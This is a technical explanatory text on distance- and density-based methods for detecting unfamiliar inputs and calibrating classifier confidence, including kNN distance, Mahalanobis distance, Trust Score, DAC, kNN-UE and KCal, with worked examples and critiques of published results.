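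The kNN distance, r_k, can be used to estimate density. A ball around the new input that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k of the n stored embeddings, so the density there is roughly k/(n × v × r_k^D), where D is the number of dimensions and v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Doubling the distance divides this estimate by 4 in two dimensions, but by more than 10^600 in 2,048 dimensions. The density values are therefore useless in high dimensions, but ranking inputs by them can still be informative.

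Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on kNN distance gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to land anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. In practice, the network determines where they land, and it may place them among the training examples.

### Normalisation, metric, k and layer

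Without normalisation, the length of an embedding can affect distances more than its direction does. Two embeddings of length 10 that point 75° apart are 12.2 apart, while an embedding of length 1 at right angles to one of them is only 10.05 away from it. After normalisation, these distances become 1.22 and 1.41, so the pair 75° apart is now closer. Sun and colleagues saw this problem on ImageNet, where unfamiliar images tended to have shorter embeddings. Normalising reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the threshold accepted by 61 percentage points, to 38%.

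When embeddings have length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same nearest neighbours, because the squared distance between two embeddings at angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ.

If k is small, the score depends on one or two stored examples, which may be mislabelled, but if k is large, the k-th neighbour can belong to another class. For photograph A, k = 4 would return 0.86, the distance to a dog. The best k also depends on the size of the datastore. Sun and colleagues found that k = 1,000 worked best with all the ImageNet training images, and k = 10 with a random 1% of them. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the k-th.

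The choice of layer determines which differences the distance can detect. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) reports that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images better than the last layer. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, distances in the last hidden layer of a ResNet detected 54.5% of photographs of house numbers, while a weighted sum of distances in several layers detected 91.5%. A plausible reason is that early layers retain textures and colours that the final layer discards.

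*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* measures distances between logits. This makes the datastore much smaller and requires no access to hidden layers. But a distance between logits is a function of the logits, so it cannot lower their refinement error. It can only recover information that softmax discards, such as a constant added to every logit.

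### Storage

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If each embedding has 2,048 four-byte numbers, storing them all takes about 10.5 GB. A random 1% takes 105 MB, and Sun and colleagues found that it detected unfamiliar images about as well as the full set. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 embeddings of 512 numbers take 102 MB. Early layers can need much more space because they may have tens of thousands of activations per image. With 20,000 activations per image, storing a single layer for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST would take 4.8 GB.

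### Mahalanobis distance to class means

Lee and colleagues avoid storing individual examples. They compute the mean embedding μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from a class mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the embeddings of a class have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A new embedding 2 units to the right of the mean has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while one 2 units above it has (2/0.5)² = 16. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2,048-number embeddings, the class means and the shared covariance matrix take up only about 25 MB.

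The method assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for all classes. The log density of an embedding z under a class is then −½ times the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. Expanding the square gives a term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is the same for every class, and other terms that are at most linear in z. Softmax cancels the common term, so the probabilities depend only on the remaining terms, which an ordinary output layer can compute. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the common term, which grows as an embedding moves away from all the classes, so it contains information that the probabilities lack.

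However, a linear output layer doesn't imply normally distributed embeddings. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others. In high dimensions, normally distributed embeddings of one class should all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2, a transformer on which the method does poorly, lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Longer embeddings received larger distances whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black images often produce short embeddings, so the method could mistake them for familiar inputs.

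Normalising the embeddings before computing the means and covariance reduced the difference between the class variances and the shared one. A measure of this difference fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the original method already worked well. Normalisation consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models.

### Trust Score

The kNN distance ignores labels, so it gives no warning that photograph C lies between cats and dogs. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a ratio that uses them:

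Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

For A, the nearest dog is at 0.86 and the nearest cat at 0.11, so the score is 7.8. For C, which the network classified as a dog, the score is 0.28/0.36 = 0.79. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The unfamiliar photograph B is far from both classes but still has a score of 1.79/0.89 = 2.0, because a ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the distances.

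Before computing the ratio, the method can remove outliers. Within each class, it discards the fraction α of training examples that are farthest from their k-th nearest neighbour. Without this step, a single dog image mislabelled as a cat could lower the scores of many correct predictions.

The team proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. A prediction with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. If two breeds look the same in half of the photographs, for example, it will often be wrong on those photographs.

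In the original experiments on five small tabular datasets, the Trust Score was better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. Its advantage on a dataset of handwritten digits shrank as the network became more accurate. On larger image datasets, it did little or no better than the classifier's confidence, and the paper calls the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. The team didn't remove outliers for these datasets, but tuning α didn't help either.

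### Agreement among the neighbours' labels

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours in every layer and count how many have a different label from the proposed class c:

α(x, c) = sum over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not c.

The method counts the neighbours that don't belong to a given class, such as "cat", and compares this count with the counts for a calibration set. Suppose it finds 75 neighbours in each of four layers, and 30 of the 300 are not cats. If 150 of 750 calibration examples have at least 30 neighbours whose labels differ from the example's true label, the credibility of "cat" is 150/750 = 0.2.

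The published method predicts the class with the highest credibility, so it can change accuracy. Accuracy went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. To keep the original predictions, one can report the credibility of the class the network chose.

On letters shown to the digit classifier, the average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%. On photographs of animals and vehicles shown to the house-number classifier, the averages were 15% and 52%. These comparisons are less favourable to credibility than they look, because credibility is not the probability of being correct. By construction, the true label of a familiar input has an average credibility of at least about 50%, and the average could be that low even for a classifier that is right 99% of the time. The drop to 6% or 15% is still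 large, but credibility needs recalibration before anyone can read it as a confidence.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested images altered to deceive the network. On photos of house numbers, their method raised accuracy from 4.7% to 80.5% against one attack, but only to 17.9% against another. An attack that targeted the neighbour search succeeded on 70% of the images, although many of them had become ambiguous to people.

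### Kernel estimates

Counting labels gives a close neighbour the same weight as a distant one. A kernel estimate uses weights that fall smoothly with distance, for example

w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2h²)),

where d_i is the distance to stored example i and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls. The estimated probability of a class is its share of the total weight. A very small h leaves only the nearest neighbour with any influence, while a very large one returns the class frequencies of the datastore.

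With h = 0.3, the estimate is 0.99 for cat for photograph A and 0.45 for dog for C. B, an unfamiliar photograph, gets more than 0.999 for cat. All its weights are tiny, but the dogs' weights are much smaller than the cats', and dividing by the total hides how little evidence there is. The problem is visible in the total weight, which is 2.09 for A and 0.01 for B. One remedy is to add a small constant to the weight of every class. With 0.05 per class, the estimates for the predicted classes become 0.97 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.45 for C.

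| | A: ordinary | B: unfamiliar | C: between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| Softmax confidence | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| kNN distance, k = 2 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Trust Score | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| Neighbours with the predicted label, k = 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Kernel estimate with added constant | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Label agreement misses B entirely, and kNN distance barely distinguishes C from A. Other methods use several signals. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), for example, combines distance-weighted support from neighbours with measures of the neighbourhood's shape and of how consistently the layers represent the input. The weights of these signals are set partly to separate familiar inputs from shifted ones, so the method needs examples of a shift.

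### Showing the neighbours as a reason for doubt

Unlike a softmax confidence, a distance score can be explained by showing the training examples that produced it. A doctor who sees that the nearest stored scans look nothing like the patient's has a concrete reason to doubt the diagnosis. To show these scans, the system must store the original images as well as their embeddings.

Papernot and McDaniel applied this to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network had classified as "basketball". An earlier study had presented the photograph as an example of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in that class showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed white tennis players on grass. They concluded that the ball had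 contributed to the first prediction, but they did not rule out an effect of skin colour. The changed prediction is better evidence of the ball's effect than the neighbours are, because the researchers showed only neighbours from the predicted class, which would have been basketball images whatever the cause.

Showing neighbours from other classes helps avoid this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The display shows the nearest 3s and the nearest examples of other digits, with their distances. The 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s, so the display reveals the same conflict as a Trust Score below 1.

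Papernot and McDaniel did not test whether such displays help users. A useful trial would measure whether people catch more of the classifier's mistakes, not just whether they like the explanation. Seeing similar-looking neighbours could also lead someone to accept a wrong answer, especially since the neighbours are selected using the same embedding that led to the mistake.

The display can also expose errors in the data. When Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images with high credibility for a class other than their recorded label, they found digits that annotators had mislabelled.

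### When distances become alike

In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart. If two points have D independent coordinates from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance between them is roughly 1/√(2D) of the average distance. That is about 50% in two dimensions and 1.6% in 2,048, where a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the others.

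Real embeddings are less affected because they vary mainly in fewer directions. In the theory behind the Trust Score, one term in the error bound for the outlier filter shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions the data occupy. A million examples reduce this factor to 0.50 if d is 10, but only to 0.99 if d is 512. Jiang and colleagues still found little benefit on the larger datasets after reducing image embeddings to 20 numbers, so dimension was probably not the only obstacle.

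High dimensions also produce hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *GICDM* (2026) measured this in ImageNet embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The most frequent 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as average in lists of the five nearest neighbours, while 10% of images never appeared in any. Without hubs, less than 1% would never appear. An interface that shows users the nearest training images as the supposed reason for doubt could therefore show the same few images repeatedly.

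### When training collapses the embeddings

A network may discard the features that distinguish an unfamiliar input from familiar ones, as when the network described earlier embedded dogs among cats. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) calls this "feature collapse".

A milder form makes the difference very small without removing it. Suppose familiar embeddings vary by about 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, and an unfamiliar input differs from them by 0.02 vertically. This difference increases the distance to its nearest neighbour from, say, 0.1 to 0.102, which no threshold on kNN distance would detect. Mahalanobis distance can in principle magnify the difference, adding (0.02/0.01)² = 4 to the squared distance. But software often adds a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and a constant of 0.01 reduces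 the contribution from 4 to 0.04.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that if the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions where the familiar ones hardly vary, their kNN distances have nearly the same distribution. The paper argues that Mahalanobis distance fails for the same reason, but doesn't claim that every possible score must fail.

This suggests that training methods that pull each class into a tighter cluster could harm distance scores. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested one such method, CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each embedding and its class centre. Ray trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured how well a score based on Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it.

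The result is weaker than the paper's title implies, because each figure comes from a single training run. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, the AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. Two runs of the same method would typically differ by about as much as the reported gap of 0.0117. Using an early layer together with the last one raised the AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937, also in single runs, and this gain is also about the size of the typical difference between runs.

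Ray's comparison with other methods has further problems. Ray's best version scored 0.948, compared with 0.897 for kNN distance and 0.679 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A small extra network produced that version's final score. The network also used the softmax probabilities and had trained on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of unfamiliar input in the test. The simpler scores had no such examples, and they used a classifier with 87.1% accuracy, while Ray's had 93.1%.

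Other researchers change the training to prevent collapse, so their methods are not post-hoc. Postels and colleagues tested whether the resulting uncertainty scores could tell a network's right predictions from its wrong ones as conditions worsened. They added blur, noise and other corruptions to photographs, and varied the weather and time of day in a driving simulator. DDU and MIR fit normal distributions to the embeddings, much like Mahalanobis distance. SNGP replaces the output layer with one whose predictions become less certain far from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, for whole images in the first two columns and for pixels in the others:

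| | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ordinary softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Several networks averaged | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU was worse than ordinary softmax on every test, and worse than chance in the simulator, even though such methods detect unfamiliar inputs well. An input's position among the embeddings shows how unusual it is, but the classifier may still be right about an unusual input or wrong about an ordinary one. Postels and colleagues therefore advise against relying on distances or densities alone to judge whether a prediction is correct. SNGP was the only one of these methods to beat softmax on three of the four tests and match it on the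 fourth. It takes its uncertainty from the class probabilities after making them sensitive to distance.

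## Turning distance into a calibrated probability

A kNN distance of 1.14 suggests that a photograph is unusual, but it is not the probability that the predicted class is right. Estimating that probability requires a correction, fitted to labelled examples, that determines how much the confidence should fall as distance grows. The easiest way to do this without changing the predicted class is to make the temperature depend on distance, because dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number never changes their order.

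### Density-Aware Calibration

Density-Aware Calibration (DAC), introduced by Tomani and colleagues in 2023, computes a separate temperature for each input:

1. Run the input through the network, take its embeddings from several layers and normalise each to length 1.
2. In each layer l, measure the distance s_l to the k-th nearest stored training embedding.
3. Compute the weighted sum S = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + … + w_L s_L.
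4. Divide the logits by S and apply softmax.

Suppose DAC uses two layers, with w_0 = 0.5, w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 2. A photograph with logits (2, 1, 0) and distances of 0.3 and 0.1 gets S = 1, so its confidence stays at 0.665. A second photograph with the same logits but distances of 0.9 and 0.8 gets S = 3, so its probabilities become 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230. The network still predicts cat for both.

DAC fits the weights on the calibration set by minimising the Brier score, which measures the squared differences between the probabilities and the true labels. The layer weights cannot be negative, since a negative weight would raise the confidence of distant inputs. S is then positive unless w_0 is negative enough to outweigh the distance terms, which a lower bound on w_0 would prevent. If all the layer weights are zero, DAC reduces to ordinary temperature scaling.

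Tomani's team uses DAC as a first step and passes the rescaled logits to a standard calibration method, such as ensemble temperature scaling, fitted on the same calibration set. Whether the predicted class stays the same therefore depends on the second step as well, since some methods, such as one-versus-rest isotonic regression, can change it.

The calibration set contains only familiar inputs, so DAC has to extrapolate from the variation among them to handle a foggy photograph. Suppose their distances in one layer run from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best temperature rises from 1.0 to 1.6 over that range. DAC extends this trend in a straight line, so an input at distance 0.9 gets a temperature of 2.4. That may be too high or too low for foggy photographs, and we can't tell which from the calibration set.

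### How much DAC improved calibration

Tomani's team tested 12 networks, three on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet. They applied 18 kinds of corruption to the test photographs, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The table shows the ECE averaged over the clean photographs and all the corrupted ones, for six of the networks:

| Network | Uncorrected | Ensemble temperature scaling | DAC, then ensemble temperature scaling |
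|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 0.133 | 0.063 | 0.039 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.305 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The main comparison paired DAC with five corrections on each network, and adding DAC lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 cases. The exception was an order-preserving network on DenseNet121, where the ECE rose from 0.110 to 0.150. The gain varied a lot. With ensemble temperature scaling, DAC cut the ECE by 39% on DenseNet169 but by only 5% on Xception.

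The vision transformer was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling alone raised its average ECE from 0.038 to 0.042. Adding DAC only brought it back to the original 0.038. Hekler and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that corrections fitted on ordinary images can leave a network worse calibrated than before under severe shift.

DAC made little difference on clean photographs. Adding it to temperature scaling changed the ECE by −0.004 on ResNet18, −0.002 on VGG16 and +0.001 on DenseNet169. The trade-off was larger on the vision transformer with parameterized temperature scaling, where adding DAC raised the ECE by 0.006 on clean photographs and lowered it by 0.040 on the most heavily corrupted ones.

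The gains look smaller under proper scoring rules than under ECE. On DenseNet169, ensemble temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score from 0.671 to 0.651, and DAC lowered it further to 0.644. On the vision transformer, neither method changed the score, which stayed at 0.581.

DAC had no clear advantage in log loss on ImageNet. A version of isotonic regression that keeps the predicted class, used without DAC, had the lowest log loss on five of the six ImageNet networks. On DenseNet169 its log loss was 2.52, compared with 2.56 for the best combination with DAC, although its Brier score was worse. A likely reason for DAC's lack of advantage is that log loss depends heavily on inputs whose true class gets a tiny probability, which are common among corrupted photographs. A correction can reduce that loss by raising all the smallest probabilities, without identifying which inputs are unusual.

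The better evidence that distance adds something comes from an experiment that varied the layers DAC could use. Distances between logits, which add no new information, lowered the ECE somewhat, and adding hidden layers lowered it considerably more. The fitted weights were concentrated in a few hidden layers, and the logit layer was never among the important ones. Giving DAC every layer did not help consistently, probably because the extra weights overfitted. By default, DAC uses the layer at the end of each main block and a few others, which comes to six layers for ResNet18 and 37 for BiT-M, a ResNet variant with many more blocks.

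DAC also worked with a tenth of the usual calibration set (1,250 images for ImageNet). Larger sets improved calibration on clean photographs but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones. More clean examples improve the fit within the range of distances they cover, but they do not make extrapolation beyond that range more reliable.

For unfamiliar classes, the team used photographs of household objects from ObjectNet, keeping only classes absent from ImageNet. On DenseNet169, DAC slightly raised the AUROC of the temperature-scaled confidence, from 0.849 to 0.855.

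In the same table, DAC with isotonic regression has an FPR95 of 4.87%, while almost all the other values for this network are between 20% and 22%. The 4.87% cannot be right, because a score that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and only 4.87% of unfamiliar ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.9513 = 0.904, and the reported AUROC is 0.858. The same combination has similarly impossible values of 5.42% and 9.14% on two other networks, so this is not a single misprint. The values between 20% and 22% are doubtful too. For temperature scaling, the FPR95 is 21.5%, but the detection error, which is normally the lowest error rate that any threshold can reach, is 22.9%. The AUROC values are therefore a safer guide.

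### Tests under real shifts

Artificial blur and noise may not resemble the changes in a deployed classifier's inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested corrections on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides stained at another laboratory. They trained 420 networks and tested DAC combined with several other corrections.

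They concluded that recent methods designed for shift do not necessarily improve much on simpler ones, and that improving calibration under shift often worsens it on familiar inputs, although Tomani's team found almost no such effect. For a single network, they found that the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration set, which helped with every correction they tried. The texture photographs presumably help because the fitting data then include some inputs on which confidence should be low, whereas DAC has to extrapolate from familiar inputs.

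Energy-based scaling, the other recent method in that study, also sets a separate temperature for each input, but it uses only the logits. It computes the logits' energy, −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is −2.41 for (2, 1, 0) and −12.41 for (12, 11, 10). Softmax gives both the same probabilities because it discards the constant added to every logit, while the energy keeps it. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it performed about as well as corrections that used DAC as a first step, and sometimes better.

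So the raw logits may already contain part of what DAC learns from the neighbours. The comparison isn't quite fair to DAC, because energy-based scaling is also fitted on unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues note that energy-based scaling got its best results on corrupted photographs when combined with DAC, so distance still seems to have helped.

### Using the neighbours' labels

DAC ignores the labels of the neighbours it finds. If an input classified as a cat lies close to many training examples, DAC gives it a low temperature even if most of those examples are dogs. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, added the labels in a method called kNN-UE. It uses only the last hidden layer and multiplies the logits by

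W = α × (average of exp(−d_i/τ) over the K neighbours) + λ × (S/K + b).

Here d_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour, K is the number of neighbours, and S is now the number of them that have the predicted label. The first term shrinks as the neighbours get farther away, at a rate set by τ, and the second grows as more of them have the predicted label. Multiplying by W is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/W. The team fits α, τ, λ and b on the calibration set to minimise the log loss.

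Hashimoto's team illustrates the method with α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5, b = 0.1 and three neighbours. If the neighbours are at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the distance term is 0.34. If all three have the predicted label, the label term is 0.55, so W is 0.89 and the logits (2, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.63. If only one does, the label term falls to 0.22, W to 0.56 and the confidence to 0.53.

Multiplying the logits by W is sure to preserve the predicted class only if W is positive and the same for every class. The paper describes kNN-UE as accuracy-preserving because W is a single number for all classes, but the method restricts only α, τ and λ to positive values, so a negative b can make W negative. With λ = 1 and b = −0.5, an input that is far from all its neighbours and whose predicted class matches none of theirs gets a W of about −0.5. The logits (2, 1, 0) then become (−1, −0.5, 0),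 and the prediction changes from cat to horse. Requiring b to be at least zero prevents this.

Labels can also make the method overconfident. Suppose an input lies extremely far from the training data but its three nearest neighbours are all cats. The distance term is almost zero, but with the same example parameters the label term is still 0.55. The resulting confidence is 0.52, nearly as high as for the nearby input with one agreeing neighbour. Photograph B in the earlier two-number example was such a case, since both of its distant neighbours had the predicted label.

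### Results on text

Hashimoto's team trained one language model to decide whether film reviews from IMDb are positive, and also tested it on restaurant reviews from Yelp. They trained another on the sentence pairs of MNLI and also tested it on those of SNLI. The table shows the average ECE over five runs:

| Correction | IMDb | Yelp (shifted) | MNLI | SNLI (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0442 | 0.0469 | 0.0836 | 0.0977 |
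| Temperature scaling | 0.0410 | 0.0510 | 0.0273 | 0.0392 |
| DAC | 0.0151 | 0.0235 | 0.0142 | 0.0227 |
| kNN-UE without the label term | 0.0133 | 0.0223 | 0.0128 | 0.0212 |
| kNN-UE | 0.0095 | 0.0145 | 0.0141 | 0.0180 |

The comparison may understate DAC, because Hashimoto's team applied it to every layer of the language model, which Tomani's team had found could cause overfitting. Using just one layer, kNN-UE without labels did slightly better than DAC on all four datasets, but the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

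The neighbours' labels helped on three of the four datasets, and the Yelp results suggest that they did so by helping to separate errors from correct answers. On Yelp, the label term lowered the average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones.

On MNLI, distance helped less than the ECE suggests. The Brier score, computed for the predicted class only, was 0.095 without correction, 0.083 with temperature scaling and 0.081 with kNN-UE. Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, therefore achieved more than four fifths of kNN-UE's improvement.

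Temperature scaling hardly helped on IMDb, which is suspicious because it was fitted on 12,500 reviews of the same kind, and one parameter is usually enough to remove most of a network's average overconfidence. The E-AURC, which measures how well confidence ranks errors, was 0.0106 without temperature scaling and 0.0114 with it, even though temperature scaling cannot change the order of the predictions when there are two classes. The two rows probably come from separately trained networks, so the differences between the methods on IMDb partly reflect differences in training.

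### When labels hurt the ranking of errors

Hashimoto's team also tested the methods on named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the words of a text that name people, organisations or places. They trained on broadcast news and tested on broadcast news, newswire and telephone conversations:

| Correction | ECE, broadcast | ECE, newswire | ECE, telephone | E-AURC, broadcast | E-AURC, newswire | E-AURC, telephone |
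|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.171 | 0.212 | 0.022 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| DAC | 0.016 | 0.079 | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| kNN-UE without labels | 0.034 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| kNN-UE | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.072 |

Adding labels improved calibration but worsened the ranking of errors on all three kinds of text. With labels, kNN-UE ranked errors no better than temperature scaling did. The difference is clearest on broadcast news, because the results for telephone conversations varied widely between runs.

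The team attributes this to the task having 37 labels and most words belonging to no name. A correctly labelled name can therefore have many neighbours with other labels, which lowers its confidence. In their example of six predictions, two right ones have a confidence near 1, while three wrong ones and one right one have a confidence of 0.50. Lowering the confidence of that right prediction from 0.50 to 0.45 reduces the ECE from 0.177 to 0.168, because the four predictions at 0.50 were overconfident on average, but it also ranks the right prediction below all three wrong ones.

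Calibration on telephone conversations remained poor with every method. Even the best ECE, 0.142, was almost twice the uncorrected ECE on broadcast news. The distances showed that these inputs were unusual, but the correction did not lower the confidence nearly enough.

### The cost of searching for neighbours

On the 4,908 sentence pairs of the MNLI test set, the language model alone took 8.4 seconds, kNN-UE took 9.1 and DAC took 785. Tomani's team had measured a much smaller slowdown for DAC. With DenseNet169 on ImageNet, DAC took 37 milliseconds per image, compared with 34 for ensemble temperature scaling. Fitting DAC took about 14 minutes.

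Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Tomani's team stored about 13,000 training images and searched a handful of layers, while Hashimoto's team stored all 392,702 training pairs and searched every layer. But kNN-UE searched as many pairs in one layer and added only 0.7 seconds, so searching a dozen or so layers should have added perhaps ten seconds, not the 777 that DAC added. Most of that time must come from how Hashimoto's team implemented DAC, and a better implementation would probably be far faster.

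In named-entity recognition the search runs for every word, and kNN-UE doubled the time on the broadcast news test set from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds. Hashimoto and colleagues tried three ways to speed it up:

- Product quantization cuts each embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of a few standard ones. With 32 standard pieces for each position, it reduced the datastore from 636 MB to 10 MB.
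- An inverted file index sorts the stored embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the new input. The team searched 32 of 100.
- Principal component analysis shortens every embedding, here to 128 numbers, while keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

The team added these one after another:

| Search | Time, seconds | ECE | Share of the true nearest neighbours found |
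|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.0 | 0.018 | 100% |
| Product quantization | 3.3 | 0.020 | 21% |
| … with an inverted file index | 3.3 | 0.019 | 19% |
| … and shorter embeddings | 2.9 | 0.021 | 0.02% |

With all three, the search found almost none of the true nearest neighbours, yet the ECE was far below the uncorrected 0.078. kNN-UE evidently doesn't need the exact neighbours. Other examples from the same region probably have similar distances and labels, and part of the correction is the same for every input. However, the largest gap in any confidence bin grew from 0.26 to 0.34 on broadcast news and from 0.17 to 0.24 on newswire.

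Shortening the embeddings did little harm on its own. It reduced the time to 3.4 seconds and left the ECE at 0.018, so the harm came from combining it with the other two. Recomputing exact distances to the neighbours found by the fastest search didn't help. It took 16 seconds, more than three times as long as an exact search, and the ECE rose to 0.024.

A system that shows users the nearest training examples needs a more accurate search than one that only adjusts the confidence. With product quantization, about four in five of the displayed examples would not be among the true nearest neighbours.

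### Estimating density without neighbours

A fitted density model can replace the datastore. Density-Softmax (Bui and Liu, 2024) trains a normalizing flow on the training embeddings. The flow is a neural network that estimates how densely the training data cover any point. Density-Softmax then multiplies the logits by the flow's normalized log-likelihood. A multiplier of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2.

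In the tests by Hashimoto's team, Density-Softmax took hardly any extra time but barely changed calibration. ECE fell from 0.0442 to 0.0423 on IMDb and rose from 0.0836 to 0.0842 on MNLI. This is probably because no part of the multiplier depends on whether predictions were right. The flow learns where the training data lie, but the method doesn't learn how much less accurate the classifier becomes in sparse regions. DAC and kNN-UE learn this from the calibration set.

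*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses density to calibrate the probabilities of a 3D object detector, a network that locates and classifies objects such as cars. A normalizing flow estimates the density of each object's embedding, and the method measures how far that density deviates from what is normal for the calibration set. It uses this deviation to adjust the temperature, the two parameters of Platt scaling, or the input to isotonic regression. It fits all the parameters together on the calibration set, including the weight given to density.

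### Replacing the output layer

Other methods discard the network's output layer and compute class probabilities from the embeddings. They can move probability towards a particular class, which a temperature can't do, but they may also change the predicted class.

*Taking a Step Back with KCal* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) uses a kernel estimate like the one described earlier. KCal first trains a small network to compress each embedding, usually to 32 numbers, so that this estimate predicts the training labels well. It then uses the calibration set as its datastore to avoid relying on examples the classifier may have memorised. The calibration set is also small, so for CIFAR-100 KCal stores only 160,000 numbers, about 0.2% of the size of the classifier.

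KCal's probabilities provably approach full calibration as the number of calibration examples in every class grows, but they converge slowly. If each compressed embedding has d numbers and a class has m examples, the mean squared error of the density estimate shrinks in proportion to m^(−4/(d+4)). For d = 32 this is m^(−1/9), so halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many examples.

On ImageNet, KCal lowered accuracy from 80.44% to 79.64%. It had the lowest class-wise calibration error of all the methods tested, 0.019 compared with 0.030 before correction. But it left the Brier score for the predicted class at 0.111, while an order-preserving network lowered it to 0.107 without changing any predictions.

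KCal's largest accuracy gain, from 58.5% to 66.3%, was on recordings of brain activity that a network had sorted into six patterns, including seizures. A form of matrix scaling that uses only the logits reached 63.8%, so most of the gain did not require the embeddings. In that test, the calibration and test sets could contain recordings from the same patients. When Lin and colleagues put different patients in each set, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 61.7% with KCal and to 63.2% with matrix scaling. The results varied by one to two points between runs, so neither method was clearly better.

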